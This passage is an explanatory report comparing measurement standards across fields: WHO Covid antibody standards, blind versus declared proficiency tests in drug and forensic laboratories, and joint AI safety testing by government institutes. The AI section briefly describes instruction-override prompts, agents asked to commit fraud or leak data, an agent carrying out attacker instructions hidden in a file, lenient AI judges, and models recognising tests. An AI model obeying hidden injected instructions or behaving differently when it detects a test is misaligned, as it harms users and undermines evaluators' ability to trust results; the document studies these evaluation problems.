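Coombes and colleagues tested their 11 plasma samples against several variants. The average titre was 2,940 against the original virus. It was 5 times lower against Alpha, 28 times lower against Beta, 9 times lower against Delta and 120 times lower against BA.1, the first form of Omicron. The true drop against Omicron may be larger, because many samples fell below the test's detection limit of 20 and the researchers counted them as 20.

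The WHO standard also lost strength against the variants, by about as much as individual samples did, so results in IU were misleading for comparing variants. Suppose the patient's serum and the standard both become ten times weaker against a variant. In laboratory A, the patient's titre falls from 800 to 80 and the standard's from 2,000 to 200. The calculated potency is still 1000 × 80/200, or 400 IU/mL, even though the serum has lost nine tenths of its neutralising activity. When Coombes and colleagues converted their measured titres to IU, the differences among variants were no longer statistically significant.

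They conclude that laboratories can use the standard to compare results for the same variant, but not to compare one variant with another. The first conclusion is reasonable, but their figures for agreement between laboratories cover only the original virus. Comparing results for the same variant also fails in practice once the standard is too weak against that variant to measure. A secondary standard made from similar plasma was 60 times weaker against BA.1 than against the original virus, and 450 times weaker against the later Omicron variant BA.5.2.1.

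Laboratories can instead report the fold drop, which is a serum's titre against an older virus divided by its titre against the new one. Both titres come from the same laboratory, so a constant difference between laboratories cancels out, but the loss of titre against the new virus remains visible. *A Global Collaborative Comparison of SARS-CoV-2 Antigenicity Across 15 Laboratories* (Brangel, Tureli and colleagues, 2024) tested how well this works. The laboratories received the same plasma pool, and most used the same virus isolates. Some used pseudoviruses, which are safer viruses that carry the coronavirus's spike protein. On average, pseudovirus tests gave titres about nine times as high as one common type of live-virus test. The fold drops still agreed well, typically to within a factor of about 1.5, although one laboratory's results for three variants were outliers.

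But a fold drop depends on the serum and the starting virus, so different figures for the same variant can all be correct. For BA.1, Brangel and colleagues found a 6.5-fold drop from Alpha, using plasma from people who had been both vaccinated and infected. For the same variant, Coombes and colleagues found a 29-fold drop from the original virus in people with three vaccine doses and a 120-fold drop in people who had only been infected.

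The virus stock may matter as well. Coombes and colleagues found that titres against two stocks of the Gamma variant differed by a factor of 3.6, even though the stocks had identical spike sequences. Brangel and colleagues, however, suggest that matching the sequences may be enough.

### A stable material and a moving question

A reference material can fail because it deteriorates. Producers guard against this with stability tests, expiry dates and cold storage, as they do for rice flour. When they replace a batch, they measure the old and new materials side by side, in what is called a bridging study, so that the new one can be assigned a value in the same units.

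The Covid standard had a different problem. If NIBSC had tested an ampoule against the original virus in 2022, it should have found the same activity as in 2020, and the standard would have passed a stability test. But by then doctors and vaccine makers needed to know about Omicron. A bridging study does not solve this, because a faithful copy of the old material is equally out of date. (A fixed set of AI test tasks can also become outdated while it stays intact, which is a separate problem from changes in the model.)

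The standard also ran out. NIBSC had shipped more than 2,400 units to 581 customers in 46 countries by July 2021, and WHO (2022) reports that the stock was gone by August. NIBSC offered a secondary standard in the meantime, but its *Working reagent for anti-SARS-CoV-2 immunoglobulin* (2021) shows that the material came from people who had recovered by spring 2020, so it did not solve the problem of the variants.

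### What the new standards solved

WHO eventually responded by replacing the first International Standard with a like-for-like second one, code 21/340, made from the plasma of seven people in Britain who had recovered between May and August 2020. After measuring it against the first standard, WHO assigned it 356 IU per ampoule, or 1,424 IU/mL. The instructions for users, NIBSC's *2nd International Standard for anti-SARS-CoV-2 immunoglobulin* (2022), restrict it to tests with virus from early 2020. Laboratories that calibrate for variants should use another new standard, 21/338, which comes from about 265 people who had been vaccinated and infected with a pre-Omicron form of the virus.

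The third part was a panel of five samples, each from people infected at a different stage of the pandemic, up to BA.1. NIBSC's *First International Reference Panel for antibodies to SARS-CoV-2 variants of concern* (2023) assigns the samples no units and gives potencies for guidance only. The table compares the figures for the oldest sample, from people infected before the variants appeared, with those for the second standard.

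| Virus used in the test | Second standard, relative to the first (IU/mL) | Oldest panel sample, relative to the new standards (IU/mL) |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | 1,424 | 373 |
| Alpha | 1,414 | 599 |
| Beta | 843 | 1,075 |
| Gamma | 680 | 1,110 |
| Delta | 1,663 | 261 |
| Omicron | 1,882 | 498 |

The first two standards are interchangeable for a variant if its figure in the middle column is close to 1,424. This is true for the early virus and Alpha, but not for Gamma. A laboratory that assumed 1,424 IU/mL in a Gamma test would report results about twice as high as with the first standard. WHO warns in its manual that frequent replacement can make a unit drift. Here a single replacement shifted the unit for some variants, even though the donors had recovered in the same year.

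The last column shows the distortion that Coombes and colleagues warned about. The sample lost strength against Beta, but the standard lost even more, so the sample appears almost three times as strong against Beta as against the virus its donors had caught.

*COVID-19 vaccination induces cross-neutralisation of sarbecoviruses related to SARS-CoV-2* reports that the two new standards neutralised the original virus about equally, but the variant standard neutralised Omicron variants more strongly than the like-for-like replacement did. This makes the variant standard an improvement for Omicron, because a standard that starts out stronger remains measurable for longer as the virus changes.

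The new materials took a long time to arrive. The instructions for the second standard are dated December 2022, about 16 months after the first ran out and two years after WHO designated the first variant of concern. NIBSC issued the variant panel in April 2023. By then XBB.1.5 was spreading quickly, and Brangel and colleagues found that even the variant standard was about 64 times weaker against XBB.1.5 than against Alpha. In *Neutralization Activity of Standard and Hyperimmune Intravenous Immunoglobulins*, Liu, Bellusci and colleagues (2025) found that two later variants, KP.3 and XEC, resisted all the pre-2023 plasma and antibody products they tested.

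Donated plasma involves an unavoidable delay, because people have to catch a variant and recover before they can donate. Wang, Patrone and colleagues (2023), in *Monoclonal Antibodies as SARS-CoV-2 Serology Standards*, propose using monoclonal antibodies, which are copies of a single antibody that a laboratory can produce quickly for a new variant. But one antibody is a poor imitation of the mixture in a patient's blood, so laboratories would need to check its commutability for each method.

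### Whether a unit means the same in every test

The committee assigned International Units only for neutralisation. It wanted more data for binding tests, and in the meantime laboratories could report binding antibody units (BAU), with a separate scale for each viral protein. The interim reagent has 1,300 IU/mL of neutralising activity, 502 BAU/mL for antibodies to the part of the spike that attaches to human cells, and 747 BAU/mL for antibodies to a protein inside the virus. Many commercial tests report BAU/mL, and users can easily overlook that results for different proteins are not interchangeable.

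Dittadi (2022), in *Harmonization of Determination of SARS-CoV-2 Antibodies*, compared two such tests on 108 samples from patients and 60 from vaccinated people. After conversion to BAU/mL, the two tests agreed closely on average in people who had received two vaccine doses, with a median ratio of 0.98. In patients, one test typically gave 2.23 times the result of the other, and the middle 80 per cent of the ratios ranged from 1.1 to 5.6.

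Before conversion, the median ratio in patients was 3.01. Conversion reduced it by a factor of about 1.35, and reduced the ratios in vaccinated people by similar factors, because it multiplies all of a test's results by the same number. It can correct a constant difference between two tests, but not one that varies from patient to patient. Dittadi suggests that the antibodies in a recently infected person are more varied, so tests that detect different antibodies disagree more. In 13 samples taken more than 200 days after symptoms began, the median ratio was only 1.1.

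Tests also disagreed in two other comparisons. According to Dittadi, *Anti-Spike Protein Assays to Determine SARS-CoV-2 Antibody Levels* (Perkmann, Perkmann-Nagele and colleagues, 2021) found no significant harmonisation among five tests in people who had received one vaccine dose. *Vaccine-induced SARS-CoV-2 antibody response* followed 76 German healthcare workers through three doses and found that three tests ranked them similarly but gave very different values in BAU/mL.

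Knezevic and colleagues defend the standard against this kind of criticism. A common standard cannot make tests agree if they measure different things. A serum can contain antibodies that bind without neutralising, and others that neutralise but attach to a part of the virus that a particular binding test leaves out. They add that laboratories had made the same mistake with measles and rubella when they applied a protective level in IU to tests that did not measure the relevant antibodies, and then wrongly lost confidence in the standard.

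This answers much of the criticism. Dittadi's two tests used different pieces of the spike protein, so they had different measurands, and the shared unit hid the difference. But neutralisation tests can disagree as well. *Establishment of national standard for anti-SARS-Cov-2 neutralizing antibody in China* reports that China's first national standard was measured at 330 IU/mL with live virus and 520 IU/mL with pseudovirus, a statistically significant difference. The organisers did not combine the two values. A result in IU therefore still needs a note of the method and virus used.

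### How many laboratories used it

Knezevic and colleagues wanted regulators, funders, ethics committees and journals to require results in international units (IU), but many researchers never adopted these units. In *Lack of harmonisation in immunological data*, Shaver, Colijn and colleagues (2026) reviewed more than 200 studies of vaccine responses. They found 29 neutralisation tests, with results reported in over 22 kinds of unit, and could not pool the data.

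Shaver and colleagues point to several likely reasons. Many laboratories had already validated their own tests by the time the standard appeared, and recalibrating would have taken time and money during an emergency. Supplies then ran short, and researchers doubted that the standard suited the variants. Shaver and colleagues don't want every laboratory to use the same method, since the variety helped researchers discover which immune responses mattered. They recommend paying for recalibration, sharing reagents and sending research laboratories blinded samples, as proficiency schemes already do for clinical laboratories.

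## Drug-testing laboratories: results when the samples were disguised

The laboratories that measured arsenic in rice knew their samples were tests. Forensic scientists call this kind of test open or declared, and call a test blind when the sample is disguised as ordinary work. In 1981, chemists at the US Centers for Disease Control (CDC) gave the same laboratories both kinds of test and got very different results.

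### Thirteen laboratories and 262 clinics

Methadone clinics prescribe a substitute opiate to people addicted to heroin, and US clinics had to test their patients' urine to check that they had stopped using heroin. Thirteen laboratories did this work for 262 clinics. The CDC chemists sent these laboratories hundreds of urine samples of known content, some openly as tests and others disguised as patients' samples. Hansen, Caudill and Boone published the results in the medical journal JAMA in 1985 as "Crisis in Drug Testing".

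The *Los Angeles Times*, in *Soaring Demand Erodes Drug-Test Labs' Efficiency* (1986), gives the accuracy of the 13 laboratories on each kind of sample:

| | Worst laboratory | Average | Best laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open samples | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| Disguised samples | 11% | 69% | 100% |

The average error rate was therefore about 2 per cent on open samples and 31 per cent on disguised ones. The open test also did little to distinguish the laboratories from one another. If the worst scored 76 per cent and the average was 98, the other 12 must have averaged more than 99. These scores would have been almost no help to a clinic choosing a laboratory, although some laboratories were far more accurate than others in routine work.

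Only six of the 13 laboratories were acceptable at detecting methadone in the disguised samples, and only one or two were acceptable for each of barbiturates, amphetamines, cocaine, codeine and morphine. The clinics most needed the morphine test because the body turns heroin into morphine, so the test can reveal heroin use.

These averages don't show how much of the gap came from the disguise, because the two sets of samples may not have been equally difficult. The results were also several years old when they were published. Peter Bensinger, a former head of the US Drug Enforcement Administration who had become a drug-testing consultant, told the *Los Angeles Times* that the results did not reflect the tests employers were ordering in 1986. Laboratories had become more likely to confirm a positive result with a second test, for example. Boone agreed that conditions had improved but still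 expected blind results to be worse than open ones, and admitted that the CDC had no current data, "just suspicions".

*Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) reports that forensic laboratories in a 1977 national study produced more false negatives and false positives on disguised samples than on open ones. *Evaluation of mycology laboratory proficiency testing* (Reilly and colleagues, 1999) compared how well laboratories in New York State identified fungi in open tests and in patients' specimens. Error rates were similar for *Candida albicans*, but significantly higher in patients' specimens for two related yeasts and some other common fungi. The gap therefore depends on the task, so subtracting a fixed amount from an open-test score does not give the routine score.

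### Why laboratories do better when they know

One explanation is that laboratories choose who does the proficiency test. Emil deVera, a toxicologist at California's health department, told the *Los Angeles Times* that a laboratory with a "hotshot chemist" would give that person the samples, so the results would always be satisfactory.

Laboratories may also average several measurements of a test sample when they would measure a customer's sample only once. *A novel proficiency test to assess the animal diagnostic investigation process* (2025) calls this the averaging problem. Suppose a laboratory's single readings have a standard deviation of 8 per cent around the true value, and a scheme passes any result within 10 per cent. A single reading will fail about 21 per cent of the time, but the mean of four readings has a standard deviation of only 4 per cent and will fail about 1 per cent of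 the time. The laboratory looks reliable in the test, although about one customer in five gets a result outside the 10 per cent limit. The same paper reports anecdotes of laboratories that recalibrated their instruments and stopped all other work when the test samples arrived.

Test samples may also be easier to analyze than real ones. Reilly and colleagues note that the open tests used ideal specimens grown under the best conditions, which probably explains part of the gap they found. But processing can also make test samples harder to analyze, as freeze-drying can for some HbA1c methods.

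Finally, a laboratory that doubts its answer can consult another laboratory or send it the sample. The score is then weak evidence of how well the laboratory that reported the result performs on its own.

### The US ban on referring samples

CLIA, the 1988 law behind the federal limits for HbA1c tests, prohibits this. As quoted by HHS, the US health department, the law makes clinical laboratories agree to handle proficiency samples in the same way as patients' samples, except that they must never refer a proficiency sample to another laboratory, even if they would normally refer a patient's sample for further analysis. A laboratory that intentionally refers one elsewhere can lose its certificate for a year.

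HCFA, the regulator now called the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), won an early case, *Long Medical Laboratory v. HCFA*, in September 1994, according to CMS's *Hearing Index* (2022). According to the decision, the laboratory had intentionally sent proficiency specimens to a reference laboratory and its motive was irrelevant, so HCFA had to revoke the laboratory's certificate and cancel its approval to receive Medicare payments.

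Laboratories complained that such penalties also fell on people who had made an honest mistake. Fiegl (2014), in *PT referral rules bring regulatory relief for labs*, reports that new rules allowed lighter sanctions for unintentional referral. According to the trade publisher G2 Intelligence, a laboratory that repeats the offence still loses its certificate for at least a year, and its owner may not run another laboratory during that time. When CMS proposed the changes, it put laboratories that report another laboratory's results as their own in the same group as repeat offenders. In 2015, G2 Intelligence reported that an appeals board had upheld the revocation of a Texas clinic laboratory's certificate. The laboratory had admitted the facts and argued only that the penalty was too harsh. Enforcement continues, and CMS's *2025 Laboratory Registry* (2025) includes a sanction for improper referral.

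The ban applies only to proficiency-testing samples. For tests without a compulsory proficiency scheme, CMS's *Proficiency Testing and PT Referral* suggests splitting a patient's specimen with another laboratory and comparing the results, which is a useful check but not an independent test.

In a case before the HHS Departmental Appeals Board, the regulator accused a laboratory of improper referral, collaboration and "non-integration" (keeping test samples apart from the normal workload) in three test rounds in 1999. Extra care within a laboratory is harder to police than referral, because a referral leaves records at two laboratories, while a careful second look by a senior chemist may leave none. A blind test avoids this problem because the staff don't know which sample to treat with extra care.

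### Disguised samples in workplace testing

California law had required blind tests for laboratories serving methadone clinics since 1973. Two of the 13 laboratories certified under that law lost their licences because of poor results in proficiency tests. Employers who tested their own staff had no such protection. When the *Los Angeles Times* contacted 35 companies in 1986, only two were sending their laboratories disguised samples.

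The federal government was then planning to accredit the laboratories that tested its own employees. To help develop the rules, Davis, Hawks and Blanke sent open and disguised samples to 50 volunteer commercial laboratories (*Assessment of laboratory quality in urine drug testing*, 1988). HHS published its guidelines in 1988 and set up the National Laboratory Certification Program to apply them. A contractor, RTI, inspects the laboratories and prepares and scores the open test samples. The early guidelines called for at least ten such samples every other month.

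Federal agencies send the disguised samples themselves. The guidelines, reproduced in J. J. Keller's *Blind Samples Submitted by an Agency*, require each agency to send its laboratory at least 3 disguised samples for every 100 employee specimens. About three quarters of the disguised samples must be drug-free, which makes them less conspicuous and lets the agency check whether the laboratory reports drugs that are not there. SAMHSA, the HHS agency in charge, estimates in *National Laboratory Certification Program* (2024) that federal agencies test 275,000 urine specimens a year, so the minimum would be about 8,000 disguised samples.

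In *Employee Drug Testing* (1992), GAO, which audits for Congress, listed the level of blind samples among the requirements that might be changed to save money. GAO accepted that the level may have been right in 1988 but argued that circumstances had changed. The Department of Transportation (2017), which has its own testing rules for transport employers, went further and ended its requirement that they send blind specimens, effective January 2018. According to AlcoPro (2017), a supplier of testing products, the department was satisfied because 25 years of blind tests had produced no false positives.

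That is an impressive record of avoiding the error that could make an innocent driver lose a job, but it doesn't show how often laboratories missed drugs, which was the main weakness the CDC's study found. Laboratories in those years also knew that any specimen might be a test, which may be one reason they were careful. The federal agencies' own requirement remains in the guidelines.

### Houston's invented cases

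The Houston Forensic Science Center, which mainly serves the city's police, began its blind programme in September 2015. Its quality division, which is separate from the sections it tests, creates the test cases. The programme tests only the center's own staff, so it cannot show whether Houston's results agree with those of other laboratories.

For a drink-driving case, the division buys blood with a known alcohol content, removes the supplier's label and puts the tubes in the standard police kit. It invents a driver with a name, date of birth and licence number, but takes a genuine case number from the police records system. The kit then goes through the police property room with the real evidence. For other kinds of evidence, where an officer has to request the analysis, the division submits the request in the name of an officer who has agreed. It then tells the officer about the request,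 because the officer might otherwise reveal the test if an analyst called with a question.

By the end of 2018, the division had submitted 973 cases and the laboratory had completed 901. Analysts discovered 51 of them:

| Section | Completed | Discovered |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicology | 381 | 13 |
| Seized drugs | 284 | 31 |
| Fingerprint comparison | 107 | 1 |
| Fingerprint processing | 34 | 3 |
| Firearms | 25 | 3 |
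| Forensic biology | 16 | 0 |
| Digital, audio and video | 14 | 0 |

The other 40 were second examinations of firearms evidence, in which the examiner knew about the test but could not see the first examiner's conclusions. Leaving these out, the analysts discovered about 6 per cent of the cases overall and 11 per cent in seized drugs. The true share may be higher, since an analyst can suspect a test without reporting it. The centre gives a coffee-shop gift card for a correct guess and charges a dollar for a wrong one. It also asks for the analyst's reasons, which it uses to improve the disguise. (Whoever tests an AI model needs a similar count, because models can also recognise a test.)

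Hundl and colleagues report that the laboratory completed all 901 cases satisfactorily. This is strong evidence for toxicology, because a laboratory with a true error rate above about 0.8 per cent would be unlikely to complete 381 cases without an error. Forensic biology had only 16 cases, so the equivalent limit is about 17 per cent. Some cases rated satisfactory still contained mistakes. In one, an analyst captured only part of some text messages on a phone, and in another, two people overlooked a request to look for fingerprints. The centre changed its procedures after both. An ordinary proficiency test would probably have missed the second error, because it happened before the analysis began.

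Firearms examiners can also avoid errors by calling a comparison inconclusive. *Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022) covers 51 cases up to June 2021, in which examiners decided whether bullets or cartridge cases came from the same gun. The examiners never matched items from different guns or ruled out a match between items from the same gun. But of the 529 comparisons in which the items were known to come from either the same gun or different guns, they called 225 (43 per cent) inconclusive. (The paper gives 40.3 per cent because its total also includes 29 items unsuitable for comparison.) The share was 31 per cent when the items came from the same gun and 74 per cent when they came from different guns.

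The centre doesn't count an inconclusive answer as an error, and some of the evidence was deliberately poor. But an examiner who called everything inconclusive would also have no errors, so the error rate means little without the rate of inconclusive answers. Neuman and colleagues point out that open tests usually have a clear answer and give examiners little reason to be unsure.

### Whether blind testing is worth the trouble

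Cost is the usual reason laboratories don't run blind tests. In 2018, the Houston centre spent about $30,000 on supplies for blind cases and $28,000 on commercial proficiency tests. Nearly all of the $30,000 went on toxicology, because the centre has to buy the blood. Supplies for seized-drug cases cost only $165, because the police hand over drugs they were about to destroy. Staff time is the larger expense, and a small laboratory could not easily afford it. Hundl and colleagues think a programme needs at least two full-time people, and analysts also spend time on invented cases that they could have spent on real ones.

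The money spent on blind testing may help courts assess evidence. US judges may consider a method's error rate when deciding whether to admit scientific evidence, and *Solving Daubert's Dilemma for the Forensic Sciences Through Blind Testing* argues that Houston's programme will eventually supply such rates for each discipline. Open tests are a poor source of error rates if they make laboratories look more accurate than they are.

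Making a convincing sample is difficult because analysts notice small things. Houston's analysts spotted handwriting that was too neat for a police officer, and a crowbar with fingerprints where nobody would normally hold it. Two analysts who worked near each other noticed that their drug samples gave almost identical readings. One firearms examiner correctly guessed that a gun was a test because it "smelled familiar", although she had never examined it. The division responded by writing with the non-dominant hand, studying how the police pack evidence and giving similar samples to analysts who sit apart. These fixes depend on help from the police, which an outside organiser might not get.

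The test sample may also be faulty. Houston's quality division once contaminated a cocaine sample with methamphetamine, and the analyst correctly reported both drugs. If the division had relied on its expected answer, it would have wrongly recorded an error by the analyst.

A more serious objection is that invented evidence, such as a DNA profile or fingerprint, might enter a national database and turn up as a lead in a real case. Houston's staff volunteer their own fingerprints, which the centre registers under false names only in a local database. An internal check keeps the invented DNA profiles out of the national database, and the firearms cases bypass the national ballistics network. These precautions seem sensible, but they leave part of the work untested, such as the DNA database search.

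Open tests are cheaper, can cover many laboratories at once, and reveal some faults that extra care would not hide. RTI's *Drug Testing Matters* describes four errors in performance tests that arose because a chemical step, run under the wrong conditions, turned methamphetamine into amphetamine, and MDMA (ecstasy) into a related drug. Even a skilled chemist following that procedure would have got the same wrong answer. *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* (2026) compares proficiency tests to calibration checks, where a failure undermines any claim to accuracy but a pass does not guarantee accurate results in the field.

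An announced test therefore measures what a laboratory can do at its best. Most of the 13 laboratories in the CDC's study evidently had the equipment and skill to find the drugs, since they did so almost perfectly when they knew the samples were tests. Only the disguised samples measured the laboratories' routine work, which their patients' results depended on.

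## Government AI institutes: the same model tested in several countries

In late 2024, government institutes in three countries tested the same AI model to find out whether their results would agree. Nobody knew what score the model should get, whereas the CDC's chemists knew what was in every urine sample before a laboratory tested it.

The institutes belong to an international network with ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. According to *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the network now focuses on the science of evaluation and is called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK coordinates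 the network in 2026.

The network has published three joint testing exercises, in November 2024, February 2025 and July 2025. In November 2026, when these were still the only three, *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined what each member had done in them.

### Three institutes and one model

The first exercise, in October and November 2024, is the earliest published round robin among these institutes. The US, UK and Singaporean institutes tested Llama-3.1 405B, a Meta model whose weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) anyone can download. The institutes could all start from the same file, whereas the Joint Research Centre had to mill and mix rice to give every laboratory the same sample.

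They used public benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems. SQuAD 2.0 consists of short passages with questions, some of which the passage doesn't answer, so it also tests whether a model makes things up. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) acknowledged that both were probably too easy to tell good models apart. It chose them anyway because it wanted to practise testing together and was not trying to learn anything new about Llama. (The US institute also ran a third benchmark, in fourteen languages, but nobody else did, so there was nothing to compare.)

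| | GSM8K, per cent correct | SQuAD 2.0, F1 score | Prompt for SQuAD 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 96.2 (at first 89.9) | 77.5 | four examples, basic instructions |
| UK | 94.8 ± 0.6 | 73.3 ± 0.4 | no examples, basic instructions |
| US | 96.4 ± 0.5 | 82.7 ± 0.3 | no examples, detailed instructions, step-by-step reasoning |

On GSM8K, all three institutes showed the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step. The US and Singapore used the same eight examples, yet Singapore's first score was 6.5 percentage points lower. The institutes exchanged code and logs, read the transcripts together and found two causes.

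One was the limit on tokens, the word fragments in which a model reads and writes. If the limit is too low, the model runs out of tokens before it reaches its answer. The other was parsing, the way a program picks the final answer out of the model's written working. A program that looks in the wrong place will mark a correct answer as wrong. Once the institutes had dealt with both, Singapore's score rose to 96.2.

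Singapore's first result implied that the model got 10.1 per cent of the problems wrong. The corrected result implies 3.8 per cent, so more than 60 per cent of the apparent mistakes came from the test set-up. Such faults usually lower a score, so in a test for dangerous capabilities they would make a model look safer than it is.

Singapore could have repeated its own test many times without noticing that its token limit was too low, because the limit would have affected every run. The comparison exposed the fault only because the other two institutes didn't share it. If all three had set the same low limit, their scores would have agreed and nobody would have had a reason to read the transcripts.

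For SQuAD 2.0, the institutes followed the same broad strategy but wrote their prompts differently to see how much this affected scores. The US institute spent extra time improving its prompt and scored 9.4 points higher than the UK institute.

Part of that gap may have little to do with reading. The F1 score combines precision, the share of the words in the model's answer that are correct, with recall, the share of the correct answer's words that the model included. Suppose the correct answer is "1066" and the model writes "It happened in 1066". Its recall is 1 but its precision is only 1/4, so

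$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.25 \times 1}{0.25 + 1} = 0.4$$

Prompting the model to answer in as few words as possible would raise this score to 1 without improving the model's comprehension. The network doesn't report how much of the US institute's advantage came from better answers rather than better formatting.

### What the ± leaves out

The network never defines the ± in its results, but the figures match a standard error. GSM8K's test set has 1,319 problems. If a model gets 96.4 per cent of them right, the standard error from having a limited number of problems is

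$$\sqrt{\frac{0.964 \times 0.036}{1319}} \approx 0.005$$

or 0.5 percentage points, which is what the US institute reported. The same formula gives the UK's 0.6. It is only approximate for F1 scores, but with SQuAD 2.0's 11,873 development questions it gives 0.3 for the US and 0.4 for the UK, again as reported.

If each ± is one standard uncertainty, the zeta score used for arsenic in rice can show whether the UK and US results on SQuAD 2.0 agree. Neither institute had the assigned value, so the calculation simply compares them with each other:

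$$\zeta = \frac{82.7 - 73.3}{\sqrt{0.3^2 + 0.4^2}} = \frac{9.4}{0.5} \approx 19$$

A score beyond 3 is unacceptable. If the ± is an expanded uncertainty instead, the same calculation gives an En score of 19, against a limit of 1. The institutes presumably used the same questions, so any luck in the choice of questions affected both similarly and partly cancels out of the difference, which would make the real disagreement even more significant.

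On GSM8K, the corrected results are much closer. The zeta score for the UK and US is 1.6/√(0.5² + 0.6²), or about 2, which is at the edge of the acceptable range. The UK apparently used different worked examples from the other two, which may explain why its score still differs from theirs.

Both institutes' arithmetic on SQuAD 2.0 was correct. Each ± describes how much the score would vary if the benchmark contained other questions of the same kind and everything else, including the prompt, stayed the same. The standard deviation of the three F1 scores is 4.7, more than ten times the stated uncertainties. If the UK and US had each included 4.7 for the choice of procedure, their zeta score would have been 9.4/6.7, or 1.4, and their results would have agreed. Three prompts are too few for a good estimate, and nobody picked them at random, but 4.7 is a far more realistic uncertainty than 0.3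 for a claim about Llama's reading comprehension.

More questions would not help, because a benchmark four times as long would halve each ± value and double the zeta score, so the institutes would appear to disagree more strongly. The chemist with five readings of lead in water had the same problem.

The small ± is correct for the narrower claim that Llama scores 82.7 with this prompt. The measurand is then defined by the procedure, like an octane number, so the UK and US measured different things. The same ± is too small if someone reports the score without specifying the prompt.

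National metrology institutes have had a similar problem with the kilogram. Since 2019 it has been defined by a fixed value of the Planck constant, and any institute with the right equipment can realise it independently. Some use a Kibble balance, which weighs an object against an electromagnetic force, and others calculate the number of atoms in a silicon sphere. In the first formal comparison under the new definition, the results disagreed by more than the stated uncertainties allowed. The international committee for mass measurement averaged results from several comparisons into a consensus value with a standard uncertainty of 20 micrograms. Since February 2021 institutes have based their calibrations on that value rather than on their own realisations. They are meant to do so until the independent realisations agree well enough.

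AI institutes could adopt the wider uncertainty more easily than the average. The metrologists were all trying to realise one defined quantity, so the mean of their results estimates that quantity. The mean of the three F1 scores is 77.8, but no prompt produced that score, and what it estimates is unclear. In a hazard test, the highest score may matter more than the mean.

### Human and AI graders

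A program can score replies to GSM8K and SQuAD 2.0 against the answers supplied with them, but many safety tests need someone to judge whether a reply would help a criminal. Evaluators increasingly give this job to a second AI model, called the judge. The two later exercises compared such judges with human reviewers.

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports on the second exercise. Singapore tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, with prompts about crime, privacy and copyright and with attempts to override the models' instructions. The network's members translated the prompts from English into nine other languages. An AI judge and human reviewers then decided whether each reply was acceptable. The judge and the reviewers disagreed on 18.9 per cent of the replies in Japanese, 15.0 per cent in Telugu, 10.6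 per cent in Mandarin, 8.9 per cent in Farsi, 8.3 per cent in French and 6.7 per cent in Korean. In the other four languages, including English, they disagreed on no more than 5 per cent.

An overall rate of disagreement can hide a serious weakness. The Japanese team published a breakdown for 400 replies from each model on one set of prompts:

| | Unacceptable according to humans | Of these, caught by the judge | Missed by the judge |
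|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 81 | 41 | 40 |
| Model 2 | 30 | 11 | 19 |

For Model 1, the judge disagreed with the human reviewers about acceptability in only 10 per cent of the replies, but it accepted half of the replies they found unacceptable. An institute that relied on the judge would have reported that about 10 per cent of the replies were unacceptable, while the reviewers put the figure at 20 per cent. The judge never rejected a reply that the reviewers had accepted, so its errors all made the models look safer. Across the whole exercise, disagreements usually arose when a reply opened with a warning and then gave harmful information, because the judge often counted the warning in the reply's favour.

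Where the human reviewers and the judge disagreed, Vij and colleagues took the human verdict as correct. That verdict was in effect the assigned value, but it had no stated uncertainty, and there were good reasons to state one. Korean reviewers disagreed with one another, and one changed their mind on a second reading. French and English reviewers reached opposite conclusions about replies with similar content. One person graded all the Telugu replies. The Canadian team, which graded the Cantonese replies, judged them by Canadian law. T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* is out of copyright in Canada, so a prompt meant to elicit copyright infringement no longer tested for it. The Japanese team noted that reviewers could see the judge's verdict while they worked, which may have brought the two sets of grades closer together, and recommended hiding it in future.

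For the third exercise, Singapore kept the judges' verdicts on a separate sheet. The exercise tested agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks in several steps. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some asked the agent to commit fraud, and others gave it a chance to leak sensitive information. The graders now had to assess a whole sequence of actions, and they disagreed more often. One judge differed from the human reviewers in 15 to 36 per cent of cases, depending on the language, and the other in 23 to 41 per cent. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* gives the averages as about 23 and 28 per cent.

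In one task, a user asked the agent to move money from stolen accounts into a personal one, and the judges classed the request as harmless. In others, an agent started on a harmful request and then paused to ask a question. Human reviewers failed it for starting, while some judges passed it because it hadn't finished. More detailed grading criteria might settle the second kind of disagreement but not the first, which was a mistake by the judges.

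Disagreement was highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The judges were generally more lenient than the humans, but in Mandarin both were stricter. This resembles the commutability problem in HbA1c tests. An institute that uses one judge for every language has standardised its grading, but its scores still aren't comparable across languages if the judge is lenient in Telugu and strict in Mandarin.

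Some scores would have been hard to interpret even with perfect grading. One agent resisted leaking information more often in Farsi than in English, partly because it was less likely to carry out instructions an attacker had hidden in a file. The Canadian team, which also graded the Farsi results, found many more failed tool calls in Farsi. The team concluded that the agent was worse at following the hidden instructions rather than more cautious, and expected the agent to become less safe as its Farsi improved.

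### Changing the settings in the cyber tests

The third exercise also tested hacking. The UK, the EU's AI Office and Australia ran the tests (European Commission, *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise*, 2025). They used two open-weight models, which the network calls E and F, and two sets of puzzles. In each puzzle, an agent has to find hidden text by exploiting a weakness in a computer system. Cybench has 40 puzzles of professional difficulty, and Intercode has 79 that proved much easier. In the standard set-up, each agent made ten attempts at each puzzle, using up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. The institutes then changed one setting at a time.

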